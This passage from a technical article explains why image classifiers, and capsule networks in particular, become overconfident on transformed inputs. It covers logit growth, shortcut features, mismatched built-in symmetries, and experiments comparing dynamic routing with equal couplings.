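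Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, produced longer features than ordinary digits and moved the output away from the constant guess. Speckled noise did the same in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, although blur had the expected effect. The network guessed higher ages as the noise increased, and the team suggests it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

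### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

In the cosine example, the size of the logits determines how confident the network is on either side of the boundary. Guo and colleagues suggested that the logits keep growing after the labels are right, and the formula for the training loss (negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy) shows why. With two classes, and a gap m between the logit of the true class and that of the other, the loss on one image is

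loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

With two classes, the loss on a training image is 0.127 when the correct label's logit is 2 above the other, 0.018 when it is 4 above and 0.0003 when it is 8 above. The loss keeps falling as this gap grows but never reaches zero. A theorem in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) extends this to any number of classes. Once a network labels every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss.

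The cat picture from the first section has logits of 2, 1 and 0. Doubling them cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the picture shows a cat, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if it shows a dog, because the network has become surer of the wrong label. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, nothing in the training data penalizes larger logits. The network still misclassifies some new images, and the larger logits make it more confident in those errors.

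*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports that the last-layer weights of a convolutional network kept growing as it trained on CIFAR-10. After a while, the loss on held-out images began to rise, even though the share of images the network mislabeled slowly fell. The paper also proves that the weights of linear classifiers grow without limit on data they can separate perfectly.

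In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) tracked this growth directly in small networks, which they trained mostly on arithmetic problems such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, the updates pointed largely in a direction that scaled up the logits without changing any prediction. Most of these runs did not use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

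Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) found in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that, with weight decay, the gap stops growing at about log(1/ε). Here ε is a tiny constant used by Adam, a common training algorithm, and its usual setting gives a gap of 18.4, or a confidence of roughly 0.99999999. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent updates, so its steps stay large even when the loss is almost flat. It adds ε to the divisor, so once the gradients become smaller than ε, the steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. Without weight decay, the gap kept rising past that point. The experiments again used small arithmetic tasks that the network could learn perfectly, and a large image classifier may stop training long before its gap grows that large.

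*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that stopping training at a suitable time gives calibrated scores in a simple linear model with more parameters than training examples. Training the same model indefinitely gives poorly calibrated scores, even when it classifies well.

Training that enlarges the logits also affects the outputs for transformed images, because the same weights process every input. If further training multiplies the gap in the cosine example by 2.5, the gap becomes 10 cos θ. The predicted label still changes at 90°, but confidence in the wrong class at 120° rises from 0.88 to 0.99. The range of angles at which confidence is below 0.88 narrows from 60 degrees to about 23, which makes the dip in confidence easier to miss.

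Logit growth cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence on transformed images. If the only problem were that all logits were too large by the same factor, a temperature fitted on familiar images would also correct the scores on unfamiliar ones. Li and Hoiem tested this in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* with a network that labelled faces as male or female. They trained it on people aged 18 to 59 and also tested it on children and older people. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 73% on familiar ages but by only 20% on unfamiliar ones. The newer networks described above are further evidence, because they start out underconfident and their confidence still falls more slowly than their accuracy.

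### Shortcut features

Before any correction, Li and Hoiem's network had an error rate of 14.7% on the unfamiliar ages, about five times the 2.8% on familiar ones. Predictions with at least 99% confidence were 12 times more likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar ages. The photographs were not blurred or rotated, so poor image quality does not explain the errors. Li and Hoiem's explanation is that the training loss constrains the scores only where there are training images, and elsewhere the scores depend on whatever the network happened to learn.

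A network may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that goes along with the right label in the training images but has no necessary connection to it. Suppose that in a cat-and-dog classifier, shape adds 2 to the gap in favour of "cat" and fine texture adds 4. On an ordinary cat picture the gap is 6, and confidence is 0.998. If blur wipes out the texture, the gap falls to 2, and the network still answers "cat", at 0.88. If noise creates the texture that the network associates with dogs, the gap becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the network answers "dog", also at 0.88. Training gave texture a large weight because it was reliable in the training images, and the network uses the same weight when texture is no longer reliable. The age estimator that treated noise as wrinkles may have failed in this way.

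Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, blame high-frequency patterns in particular, meaning detail that changes over a few pixels. They argue that changes of camera, weather or lighting mostly affect this detail, and that networks rely on it heavily. Their training method removes some of it from some of the training images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the method lowered a variant of ECE by 40%.

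This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the method also uses a different loss and a separate rule that protects calibration on familiar images. There is more direct evidence that fine detail contributes to confidence in a reported side effect, which is that networks trained on more strongly filtered images became underconfident on familiar images.

High-frequency shortcuts explain mistakes on noisy or blurred images more naturally than mistakes on rotated or translated ones. Moving a cat to the left leaves its fur unchanged, and rotating it changes the direction of the hairs but not how fine they are. Zooming in, however, does make fine patterns coarser. A network could also rely on other shortcuts that rotation disturbs, such as the sky being at the top, but Zhang and colleagues' filter would not remove those.

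### When a built-in symmetry does not fit the task

If rotation causes the problem, one option is to design an invariant network, which gives the same output for an input and all its transformed copies, so that h(gx) = h(x) for every transformation g in a chosen set. More generally, an equivariant network's output changes in a matching way when the input is transformed. For example, when a picture is rotated, a network that outlines objects should rotate its outlines by the same angle.

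In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) studied how building a symmetry into a network affects its calibration. The effect depends on whether the task has the same symmetry. Rotation invariance is correct for classifying galaxies, which have no right way up, but incorrect for digits, because it forces the network to give the same output for a 6 and for the 9 it becomes when rotated. They call a symmetry extrinsic when the transformation produces inputs that never occur in the data, such as an upside-down 4 when all the digits are upright.

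Building an incorrect symmetry into a classifier limits its accuracy. One of the paper's examples has 20 points on a circle, 70% with one label and 30% with the other. A rotation-invariant classifier must give all 20 points the same label and the same confidence, so it can be right on at most 70% of them. It can still be calibrated if it predicts the majority label with a confidence of 0.70. With a confidence of 1, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.30.

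Their main theorem on classification gives an upper limit for the ECE of an invariant network, and for two classes this limit falls as the mismatch gets worse. The limit covers even absurd classifiers that are always right but assign no confidence to their answers. A mismatch lowers the limit by making perfect accuracy impossible, which rules these classifiers out. It does not stop a network from being overconfident, so the drop in the limit does not show that a wrong symmetry helps calibration.

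Berman and colleagues demonstrated the harm in an experiment. They arranged labelled points in spirals at different heights and trained a network built to ignore height. They varied how often points at different heights had matching labels. When the labels mostly disagreed, accuracy was below about 70% and ECE reached as much as 25%. Both improved as agreement increased, while a network without the built-in symmetry performed about the same at every level of agreement. The team designed the data to bring out the effect, so the size of the error is a poor guide to what happens on real tasks.

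The network could in principle have learned to give the conflicting points low scores. One possible reason it did not is that no two training points had exactly the same position, ignoring height, so a flexible network could fit each one confidently and then fail on new points between them. Something similar could happen with handwritten digits, since a real 9 is never an exact copy of a rotated 6.

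A correct symmetry does not reliably improve calibration either. Berman and colleagues classified galaxies with networks invariant to increasing numbers of rotation angles. Accuracy generally rose with the number of angles, but ECE showed no steady trend. A fully invariant network gives a rotated galaxy the same score as the upright one, so rotation cannot make its confidence less reliable. But if the network is overconfident on upright galaxies, it will be just as overconfident on rotated ones.

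## How routing in capsule networks strengthens a first guess

Capsule networks are another attempt to make image classifiers cope with rotated and shifted inputs. They detect parts of an object whose positions fit together, instead of relying on a symmetry fixed in advance, as invariant networks do. They recalculate the connections between parts and objects for every picture, usually in three rounds. Each round gives more weight to the classes that are already ahead, which can raise the score of a wrong class as easily as the right one.

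### Why capsules were proposed

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argued that convolutional networks generalize poorly to new viewpoints. A convolutional network uses the same feature detectors everywhere in a picture, so it handles shifts well, but it has no such mechanism for rotation, scaling or shear. Engineers have to cover these with more detectors or training pictures, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways a picture can vary. For example, ten steps each of rotation, scale and shear make 1,000 combinations.

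A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an entity, such as a nose, is in the picture. Its direction represents the entity's pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties. When a face turns, the nose turns with it, so the relation between their poses stays the same. The network can encode this relation in a matrix of learned weights and use it to predict the face's pose from the nose's. If the eyes and mouth predict the same pose for the face, their agreement is good evidence that a face is there, because long lists of numbers rarely match by chance. Rotating the picture should change all the predictions together, so they still agree.

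In an encouraging early test, Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on handwritten digits placed at random positions until both were about 99.2% accurate. On affNIST, a set of digits with small random affine transformations, the capsule network was 79% accurate and the convolutional network 66%.

Capsule networks did not do as well on larger tasks. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of them had reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 90% for the leading convolutional networks and transformers. But the routing procedure is only a few lines long, so its effect on confidence is easier to follow than that of most network components.

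### Dynamic routing step by step

The digit network of Sabour and colleagues has 1,152 lower capsules, which respond to small pieces of the picture, and ten higher capsules, one for each digit. Dynamic routing determines how much each lower capsule contributes to each higher one:

1. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output xᵢ by a learned matrix to produce a vote for the output of each higher capsule j: uᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼxᵢ. The votes then stay fixed.
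2. Every pair of capsules gets a running score bᵢⱼ, which starts at 0.
3. A softmax turns the running scores of each lower capsule into coupling coefficients, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). These are the shares of its vote that go to each higher capsule, and they add up to one. In the first round all ten shares are 0.1.
4. Each higher capsule adds up its votes, weighted by the coupling coefficients: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼuᵢⱼ.
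5. A function called squash shortens this sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction. If the sum has length r, the output vⱼ has length r² / (1 + r²).
6. The agreement between a vote and an output is their dot product, aᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ · vⱼ. It is large if both vectors are long and point the same way, and negative if they point in opposite directions.
7. The agreement is added to the running score bᵢⱼ, and the next round begins at step 3.

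After the last round, the longest of the ten output vectors gives the label, and its length is the network's confidence.

### Why a small lead grows

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, combined the update and the softmax into one equation:

new cᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ cᵢₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

Each round multiplies each coupling coefficient by the exponential of its agreement, then rescales the coefficients to add up to one. Suppose there are two higher capsules and a vote's agreement with the first is always 0.5 higher than with the second. The ratio of the two couplings then grows by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65, every round. The favoured coupling is 0.50 in round one, 0.62 in round two, 0.73 in round three and 0.99 in round ten.

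The gap in agreement tends to widen. When a higher capsule receives a larger share of a vote, its output becomes longer and points more in the direction of that vote, which raises the agreement in the next round. The other capsule's share falls by the same amount, and its output usually gets shorter.

A small example shows the effect on confidence. Four lower capsules vote for classes A and B. The votes for each class all point in one direction, with length 1 for A and 0.8 for B.

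| Round | Share of each vote going to A | Length of A | Length of B | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

After one round of routing, the two classes are nearly tied. After ten, A has a confidence of 0.94 and B's is close to zero. The picture and the votes have not changed, so the evidence for A is no stronger than it was at the start.

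The table would be the same if B were the right answer. Suppose the picture is a 1 turned on its side, and the votes for "7" are slightly longer than those for "1". Routing then increases the difference in favor of "7". The true label affects the votes only through the weights learned in training, and those weights may fit upright digits much better than rotated ones.

Yang, Li and Yu (2021) point out in *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* that dynamic routing relies on a hidden assumption that the active higher capsules are the correct ones. They were mainly concerned with training, where strengthening a wrong class can slow learning. Their alternative uses the labels of the training pictures to help set the couplings, which lengthen the right class capsule and shorten the others. This reduced the error rate on small photographs from 15.3% to about 14%. A new picture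 has no label, so such a method can improve the couplings in advance but cannot check the answer.

The argument for routing is that agreement is evidence of correctness, because the parts of a real object should make matching predictions. This depends on the lower capsules representing parts, but Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 network designs and found no sign of the expected hierarchy of parts and wholes. They also found that stronger affine transformations changed the lengths of the capsules more, even though these transformations change only an object's pose, not whether it is present.

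A's score grows from round to round, but that does not prove that routing makes a trained network overconfident. Training adjusts the votes to suit the number of rounds, so a network trained without routing could reach the same output lengths by producing longer votes. Only an experiment can show how much routing adds to the network's overconfidence.

### Where the loop comes to rest

According to the equation of Paik and colleagues, a coupling coefficient stops changing only if it is zero or if the vote agrees equally with every higher capsule that still receives part of it. An exact tie is unlikely and would not last, because the slightest difference would grow. Realistically, then, the coefficients settle only when each vote goes entirely to one higher capsule. Paik and colleagues always observed this outcome when they let the rounds continue, and they never saw the coefficients oscillate.

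Routing strengthens a first guess for a mathematical reason. Let r be the length of a higher capsule's weighted sum before squashing. Routing never lowers the total of r − arctan(r) over all the higher capsules, because the slope of this total with respect to a coupling coefficient equals the agreement. The total does not depend on the true label, and it is a convex function of the couplings, so its highest values are at the corners of the permitted range, where every coupling is 0 or 1.

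Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) wrote in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* that the squash function ruled out any sensible objective for the routing rounds. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) describes the rounds as steps that reduce a concave objective, and proves that they converge to a local optimum. A local optimum may not be the best one, and the couplings start out equal, so the result depends heavily on which class leads after the first round.

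### How one-sided the couplings become in trained networks

Paik and colleagues plotted histograms of the coupling coefficients for dynamic routing and three other routing algorithms. The coefficients became more extreme with each round, and after ten rounds most were close to 0 and a few were close to 1.

Paik and colleagues also checked how often routing changed the first guess. For a network trained briefly on MNIST digits, they compared the class with the largest summed vote before routing with the class that had the largest total coupling after it. Both choices were right on 95.75% of the images and both were wrong on 2.50%, so exactly one was right on only 1.75%. Routing mostly confirmed the class that was already ahead. They conclude that one-sided couplings make the network overconfident, but they inferred this from the couplings, since their experiments measured accuracy rather than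 confidence.

Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues (2019), in *Capsule Networks with Max-Min Normalization*, found nearly the opposite when they looked at the couplings for one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image in trained networks. After the usual rounds of routing, most couplings were still at their starting value of 0.1, and only a few had moved far from it.

The number of lower capsules may explain the difference. A class capsule needs a weighted sum of length 3 to reach a confidence of 0.9. Zhao and colleagues' digit network builds this sum from 1,152 votes, so each vote can be very short, which makes its agreement with the output tiny. Paik and colleagues used a 34-layer ResNet whose 512 final features would make only 32 lower capsules of 16 numbers each, so each vote had to be much longer.

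To estimate roughly how much this matters, assume that all votes for the leading class are identical, the other nine classes get no agreement, and the leading class reaches a length of 0.9 in round three.

| | 1,152 lower capsules | 32 lower capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling to the leading class, round 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Round 3 | 0.104 | 0.19 |
| Round 10 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

In three rounds of routing, the feedback has very little effect when there are over a thousand lower capsules, but it nearly doubles the leading coupling when there are only a few dozen.

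Sabour and colleagues also measured signs of weak feedback in the large network. After long training on MNIST, the running scores changed by only 0.007 on average in the second round and by 0.00001 in the fifth. Each score changes by the agreement, so nearly all agreements must have been close to zero, or positive and negative ones must have cancelled. A few scores could still have kept growing. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds, partly because more rounds tended to overfit the training data.

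In deeper capsule networks, many couplings hardly depend on the picture. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained networks with four routing steps, in which the starting scores were learned instead of set to zero. By their measure, a capsule in the second or third layer effectively sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it. Training had largely fixed these routes before the network saw a new picture. The couplings to the class capsules varied more, with each capsule's output effectively going to 3.8 of the ten. Feedback for an individual picture can therefore change the couplings most in the last step, which produces the confidence score.

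Zhao and colleagues considered the nearly equal couplings a defect and replaced the softmax with a rescaling of the running scores that sets each lower capsule's highest coupling to 1 and its lowest to 0. A lower capsule can then give full support to several classes, but the rescaling also stretches tiny differences in agreement across the whole range from 0 to 1. The change improved accuracy on all five of their datasets, but that does not show whether it improved the confidence scores.

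### What the length of a class capsule means

Squash turns a weighted sum of length r into a confidence of r² / (1 + r²), so lengths of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Sabour and colleagues chose this formula because it shrinks short vectors to almost nothing and long ones to just below 1. Mitterreiter and colleagues used 1 − exp(−r), which gives 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95 for the same lengths. Like softmax, neither formula ensures that the confidence matches how often the network is right.

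The lengths of the class capsules also do not have to add up to one. Sabour and colleagues wanted the network to recognize two overlapping digits in one picture, so two class capsules can be long at once. Zhao and colleagues found several long class capsules at once for CIFAR-10 photographs, even though each photograph has only one correct label. All ten capsules can be short, which would be a sensible response to a picture without a digit. A softmax over ten classes cannot give every class a score near zero, because its highest score is always at least 0.1.

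This freedom removes a safeguard that ordinary classifiers have. At the point where an ordinary classifier's label changes, its two leading scores tie, so its confidence has to fall to 0.5 or less. Two class capsules can tie at 0.9, so a capsule network could switch from "1" to "7" without any dip in confidence. Routing works against such ties because it tends to lengthen one class capsule at the expense of the other, but this makes the network favor one class more strongly.

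Sabour and colleagues trained the class capsules with a margin loss. For a class capsule of length L, it is

- max(0, 0.9 − L)² if the class is in the picture
- 0.5 × max(0, L − 0.1)² if it is not

The loss is zero once the capsule for the right class is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1. Unlike the usual training loss, it therefore stops enlarging the scores once the network has learned the training pictures. But it does not require a capsule's length to match how often its class is the right one.

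The mismatch can be calculated. Suppose that among many pictures that look the same to the network, a share p contains a certain digit. The length that gives the lowest average margin loss is

L = (0.1 + 1.7p) / (1 + p)

If half of the pictures contain the digit, the best length is 0.63, not 0.50. If a fifth do, it is 0.37, and if all do, any length from 0.9 upwards is equally good. With two classes that are each right half the time, both capsules would have a length of 0.63. A capsule network can therefore minimize its training loss and still be miscalibrated, even on familiar pictures. The usual loss (negative log-likelihood) would be lowest when the score equals the share of pictures that contain the digit.

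### EM routing

In 2018, Hinton and colleagues tried to make routing more principled. Each capsule in their version has a separate number for the probability that its entity is present, instead of using the length of the pose vector. The routing rounds use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for finding clusters in data. The votes are the data points, and each higher capsule is a cluster with a centre and a spread in each of 16 dimensions.

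Every round has two steps. In the first, each higher capsule calculates the centre and spread of its votes, weighted by their current shares. It becomes more active if it has many votes that lie close together. In the second, each vote is divided among the higher capsules again, in proportion to

activation of the capsule × density of its cluster at the vote

A tight cluster has a very high density near its centre, so it receives most of the votes there. Suppose two higher capsules, A and B, are equally active and a vote lies at the centre of both clusters, but A's spread is half of B's in each of the 16 dimensions. The density is then 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times higher for A, and A receives more than 99.99% of the vote. A fixed schedule also makes the activations more sensitive with each round, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

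At the extreme, a cluster shrinks onto a single vote, so its spread approaches zero and its density grows toward infinity. This failure is called variance collapse. Paik and colleagues suggest that capsule networks are especially prone to it because they have few votes per cluster, with only nine times as many lower capsules as higher ones in a typical layer. They again found that repeated rounds of routing left each lower capsule connected to a single higher one.

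EM routing can also drop a class that was doing well. Hinton and colleagues show a picture of a toy plane that their network confused with a car in the third round, and they describe this kind of failure as rare. Extra rounds can therefore sometimes replace the first guess instead of strengthening it, and the replacement may be wrong.

### Routing that allows for uncertainty

One way to prevent variance collapse is to stop a cluster from becoming certain after very few votes. In *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias (2019) gave each cluster a prior, an initial assumption about its centre and spread that acts like a few extra data points. With the prior, a single vote can no longer reduce the spread to zero. They also calculated the activations only after the last round, so a capsule could not attract more votes by becoming active early.

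Their network was 98.1% accurate on affNIST after training on ordinary digits, well above earlier capsule networks. It therefore handled small affine transformations better, but this result doesn't show that its scores were reliable. The team left calibrated uncertainty to future work.

A year later the same team removed the routing rounds. *Introducing Routing Uncertainty in Capsule Networks* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias, 2020) treats the connections between parts and objects as uncertain and learns a probability distribution for them during training. All pictures share this distribution, so the network does not repeatedly adjust the connections in favour of whichever class is leading for one picture. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, lists hidden parts, noise and symmetrical objects among the reasons for such uncertainty.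 A ball, for example, looks the same in every orientation, so its pose gives little information about the object it belongs to.

To classify a picture, the network can draw several sets of connections at random and average the resulting scores. If the answer depends on which connections it draws, the average is spread over several classes. In the 2020 experiments, assumptions that favoured nearly equal connections fitted the training objective better than other assumptions, which suggests that lower capsules did better by dividing their votes among objects than by giving them all to one.

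The team used entropy to measure how spread out the average scores were. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Using ten random draws per picture, they found high entropy for toys seen from difficult, unfamiliar angles. The scores therefore changed with the viewpoint, but higher entropy alone does not show whether they fell as far as accuracy did. For their main accuracy results, the team used the average connections instead of random draws, and a user who does the same gets no measure of how much the answer depends on the connections.

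## What experiments show when routing is switched off

Routing can strengthen a wrong first guess, but training may adjust the votes to compensate, so only measurements can show how routing affects a trained network. The simplest test is to run a single round of routing. Every coupling coefficient then keeps its starting value, and the network adds up the votes with equal weights.

Several teams have found that capsule networks lose little or no accuracy when routing is switched off. They have published far less about the effect on confidence, and the clearest result comes from a single photograph of a car.

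### A car mistaken for a truck

In the master's thesis *Capsule Networks Robustness against Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, De Marco (2020) compared versions of DeepCaps, a capsule network with more layers than the original design. One used the usual three rounds of dynamic routing, and another used one round in each of the two layers where DeepCaps routes votes. De Marco trained these two versions separately, then showed them the same CIFAR-10 photograph of a car before and after an affine transformation.

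| Photograph | Answer of both networks | Confidence, three rounds | Confidence, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | car (right) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Transformed | truck (wrong) | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Both networks made the mistake, so it did not depend on repeated routing. With one round of routing, confidence fell by 0.06 when the answer became wrong, but with three rounds it rose by 0.04. A user who double-checked only answers with confidence below 0.90 would have checked the three-round network's right answer and accepted its wrong one.

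To see what routing had done, De Marco calculated a coupling factor for each class. This is the sum of the class's coupling coefficients from all lower capsules, minus the smallest sum among the ten classes. If 100 lower capsules each start with a coupling of 0.1 to every class, all ten sums are 10 and all ten factors are 0. Routing does not change the total of the ten sums, so if any factor rises above 0, the class with the highest factor must have gained coupling through routing.

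After three rounds of routing, "car" had the highest coupling factor for the original photograph and "truck" had the highest for the transformed one. Routing favoured the predicted class both times, as expected from the feedback described in the previous section. The coupling factors alone do not show how strongly routing favoured that class, because the strength also depends on the number of lower capsules.

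De Marco's second example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, is less alarming because the routed network's confidence in its wrong answer was only 0.42, which would prompt a user to check it. Routing strengthened the couplings to "2" and "6" about equally, and the network chose the wrong class. It made this error on the original digit, while the one-round network labelled both the original and the transformed digit correctly.

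### Where the wrong votes come from

*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy results of the same experiments and proposes an explanation. The matrices that produce the votes hold the relations between parts and objects that the network learned in training. On some inputs these matrices link the parts to a wrong class, and routing amplifies these wrong relations along with the correct ones.

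Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, explain why a transformation could produce such votes. In the original capsule network, each lower capsule takes its input from a fixed patch of the picture and has its own matrices, which are trained only on what appears in that patch. Rotating a digit may put a stroke in the patch that never appeared there during training, and the resulting vote can be meaningless.

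Gu and Tresp tested this idea by making all lower capsules share the same matrices, so that each could use what the others had learned. Without any routing, the change raised accuracy on affNIST from 81.81% to 93.21%. This supports the view that poor votes cause many of the errors on transformed digits.

Poor votes alone do not explain a confident error, because votes pointing in random directions would largely cancel out and leave every class capsule short. To reach a confidence of 0.92 in "truck", many votes have to agree on the same wrong class. Such agreement is plausible for cars and trucks, which share parts such as wheels and windows, but may be less common for classes that look less alike.

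### Accuracy without routing

If routing helps a network recognize transformed objects, removing it should lower accuracy on them. Three teams tested this by comparing dynamic routing with equal couplings. Marchisio and colleagues used affNIST and made two more datasets, affCIFAR from CIFAR-10 and affGTSRB from a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They rotated the pictures by up to 20 degrees, moved them by 10% to 25% of their size and stretched or shrank them by up to 20%, none of which changes the correct label.

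Paik and colleagues used MNIST digits that they had rotated or moved off-centre. In 2021, Gu, Tresp and Hu used affNIST again, with the shared-matrix network, in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. The table gives accuracy on the transformed pictures.

| Test pictures | Team | Equal couplings | Dynamic routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| affNIST | Marchisio and colleagues | 87.72% | 87.60% |
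| affGTSRB | Marchisio and colleagues | 84.54% | 84.14% |
| affCIFAR | Marchisio and colleagues | 79.86% | 78.66% |
| MNIST, rotated up to 180° | Paik and colleagues | 61.68% | 59.07% |
| MNIST, moved off centre | Paik and colleagues | 99.02% | 96.36% |
| affNIST, shared matrices | Gu and colleagues | 93.55% | 90.07% |

Equal couplings did at least as well in every row, but the first three differences are too small to mean much. The largest of them, on affCIFAR, is 1.2 percentage points, or 120 of 10,000 photographs. This gap between two single networks could be chance, since accuracy varied by about one point between runs when Gu and Tresp trained routed networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 from five different random starting points. On the traffic signs, the routed DeepCaps was already less accurate before the transformation, and it then lost slightly less accuracy than the version with equal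 couplings (11.2 points against 11.7).

The later rows are stronger evidence because they average several training runs, three for Paik and colleagues and five for Gu and colleagues. Paik and colleagues also tested four other routing algorithms, including EM routing, and all four did worse than equal couplings on both rotated and shifted digits. Accuracy on the rotated digits is low for every method partly because the test includes upside-down sixes and nines with their original labels.

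More rounds of routing did not help either. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, Paik and colleagues' network was 88.4% accurate with three rounds of dynamic routing, 86.5% with ten, and 90.9% with equal couplings.

All these comparisons use networks trained separately for each kind of routing. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Paik and colleagues trained networks with routing on smallNORB, a set of grey photographs of toys from many angles, and switched to equal couplings only for the test. After the switch, accuracy rose from 91.11% to 91.39% for networks trained with dynamic routing, and from 91.17% to 91.61% for those trained with EM routing. These changes are within the variation between runs, so routing at test time contributed little to the trained networks' accuracy.

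Gu and Tresp offer a mathematical reason. Each class capsule adds up terms of the form cᵢⱼWᵢⱼxᵢ, where c is the coupling coefficient, W the learned matrix and x the lower capsule's output. Doubling the coupling coefficient has the same effect on the sum as doubling the length of the vote, Wᵢⱼxᵢ, so a network without routing can produce the same sum if it learns the matrix W′ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼWᵢⱼ.

The matrices stay fixed after training, so the replacement is exact only if the couplings are the same for every picture. In some layers of the deep networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues studied, the couplings hardly depended on the picture. They vary more in the step that produces the class scores.

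Gu and Tresp trained capsule networks with and without routing and tracked the agreement between votes and class capsules during training. In both kinds of network, agreement grew for the right class and shrank for the others, so training without routing does not guarantee lower confidence scores.

### The original advantage of capsule networks

In 2017, Sabour and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on affNIST for their capsule network and 66% for a convolutional one. Gu and Tresp later reached 81.81% with a similar capsule network that had no routing, after stopping its training when it matched the earlier capsule network's accuracy on untransformed digits. They took the 79% from the earlier work instead of training a routed network under identical conditions, so the difference of almost three points is uncertain. But their result suggests that the original advantage over the convolutional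 network didn't depend on routing.

Gu and colleagues trace much of the capsule network's advantage to a weak baseline. The 2017 convolutional network lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each feature over all positions in the image, so its location matters less. When they added this step and used the same convolutional layers as the capsule network, the convolutional network reached 94.11% accuracy on affNIST. It had 5.3 million parameters, compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million.

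The capsule network also had larger filters, which covered 9 by 9 pixels of the picture at once, compared with 5 by 5 for the convolutional network. When Gu and colleagues used 5-by-5 filters in both, accuracy on transformed digits was 70.3% for the capsule network and 66.1% for the convolutional one. This reduced the gap from 13 points to about four, although the smaller filters lowered the capsule network's accuracy on untransformed digits from 99.2% to 98.2%.

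A small online reproduction, cybertronai's *affNIST robustness test*, found no advantage for the capsule network, which was 85.5% accurate on transformed digits, compared with 87.5% for the convolutional network. This is weak evidence against the original result, because both networks were tiny, each had a single training run on 5,000 digits, and the real affNIST was unavailable, so the test used a substitute with milder shears and shifts. The capsule network was also 2.5 points behind before the transformation, so it lost slightly less accuracy than the convolutional network.

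### Does routing make confident errors more common?

Accuracy can't show whether routing makes a network more confident when it is wrong, because two networks can make the same mistakes with very different confidence scores. The remaining evidence is the scores in De Marco's thesis for individual pictures. On affCIFAR, the accuracy figures imply about 2,130 errors by the routed network and 2,010 by the one-round network, but the thesis gives confidence scores for only one transformed photograph. It does not report either network's mean confidence on its errors.

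Another of De Marco's examples is an adversarial digit, which an algorithm had altered slightly to fool the network. The one-round network still labelled it correctly, while the routed network chose a wrong label with increased confidence. Over the whole MNIST test, however, the routed network was more accurate under this attack. A single example can therefore show the opposite of the overall result, and the same could be true of the car.

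De Marco's two versions were also trained separately, and networks with identical designs can give different scores to the same picture if they start from different random weights. The versions also differed in the number of rounds in an earlier layer. The difference between 0.92 and 0.79 therefore cannot be attributed to the final routing step alone.

The routed network may also give higher scores in general. It was 0.03 more confident when the car was correctly labelled and 0.13 more confident when the car was mislabelled as a truck. If routing raised all scores similarly, a correction fitted on ordinary pictures could undo much of the effect. It would be more serious if routing raised the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, as it did for this car, because wrong answers would then be harder to identify.

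An earlier observation appears to suggest the opposite. *CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) tested a routed capsule network and VGGNet, a nine-layer convolutional network, on transformed traffic signs. Some shifts and zooms fooled both networks, but the capsule network was less confident in its wrong answers. It was also less confident when both networks correctly recognized a stop sign rotated by 30 degrees.

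The capsule network's scores may not be comparable with VGGNet's, though. Elsewhere in the same work, the capsule network labelled an unaltered speed-limit sign with a probability of only 0.037 and a children-crossing sign with 0.042. Applying a softmax to the lengths of the 43 class capsules would produce numbers this low. Even if one capsule had a length of 1 and the others 0, the highest probability would be e / (e + 42), or about 0.06. If the comparison with VGGNet used the same scale, the capsule network's confidence would have been low for every sign, rotated or not. The two networks also differ in much more than routing.

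### Recent work on capsules and uncertainty

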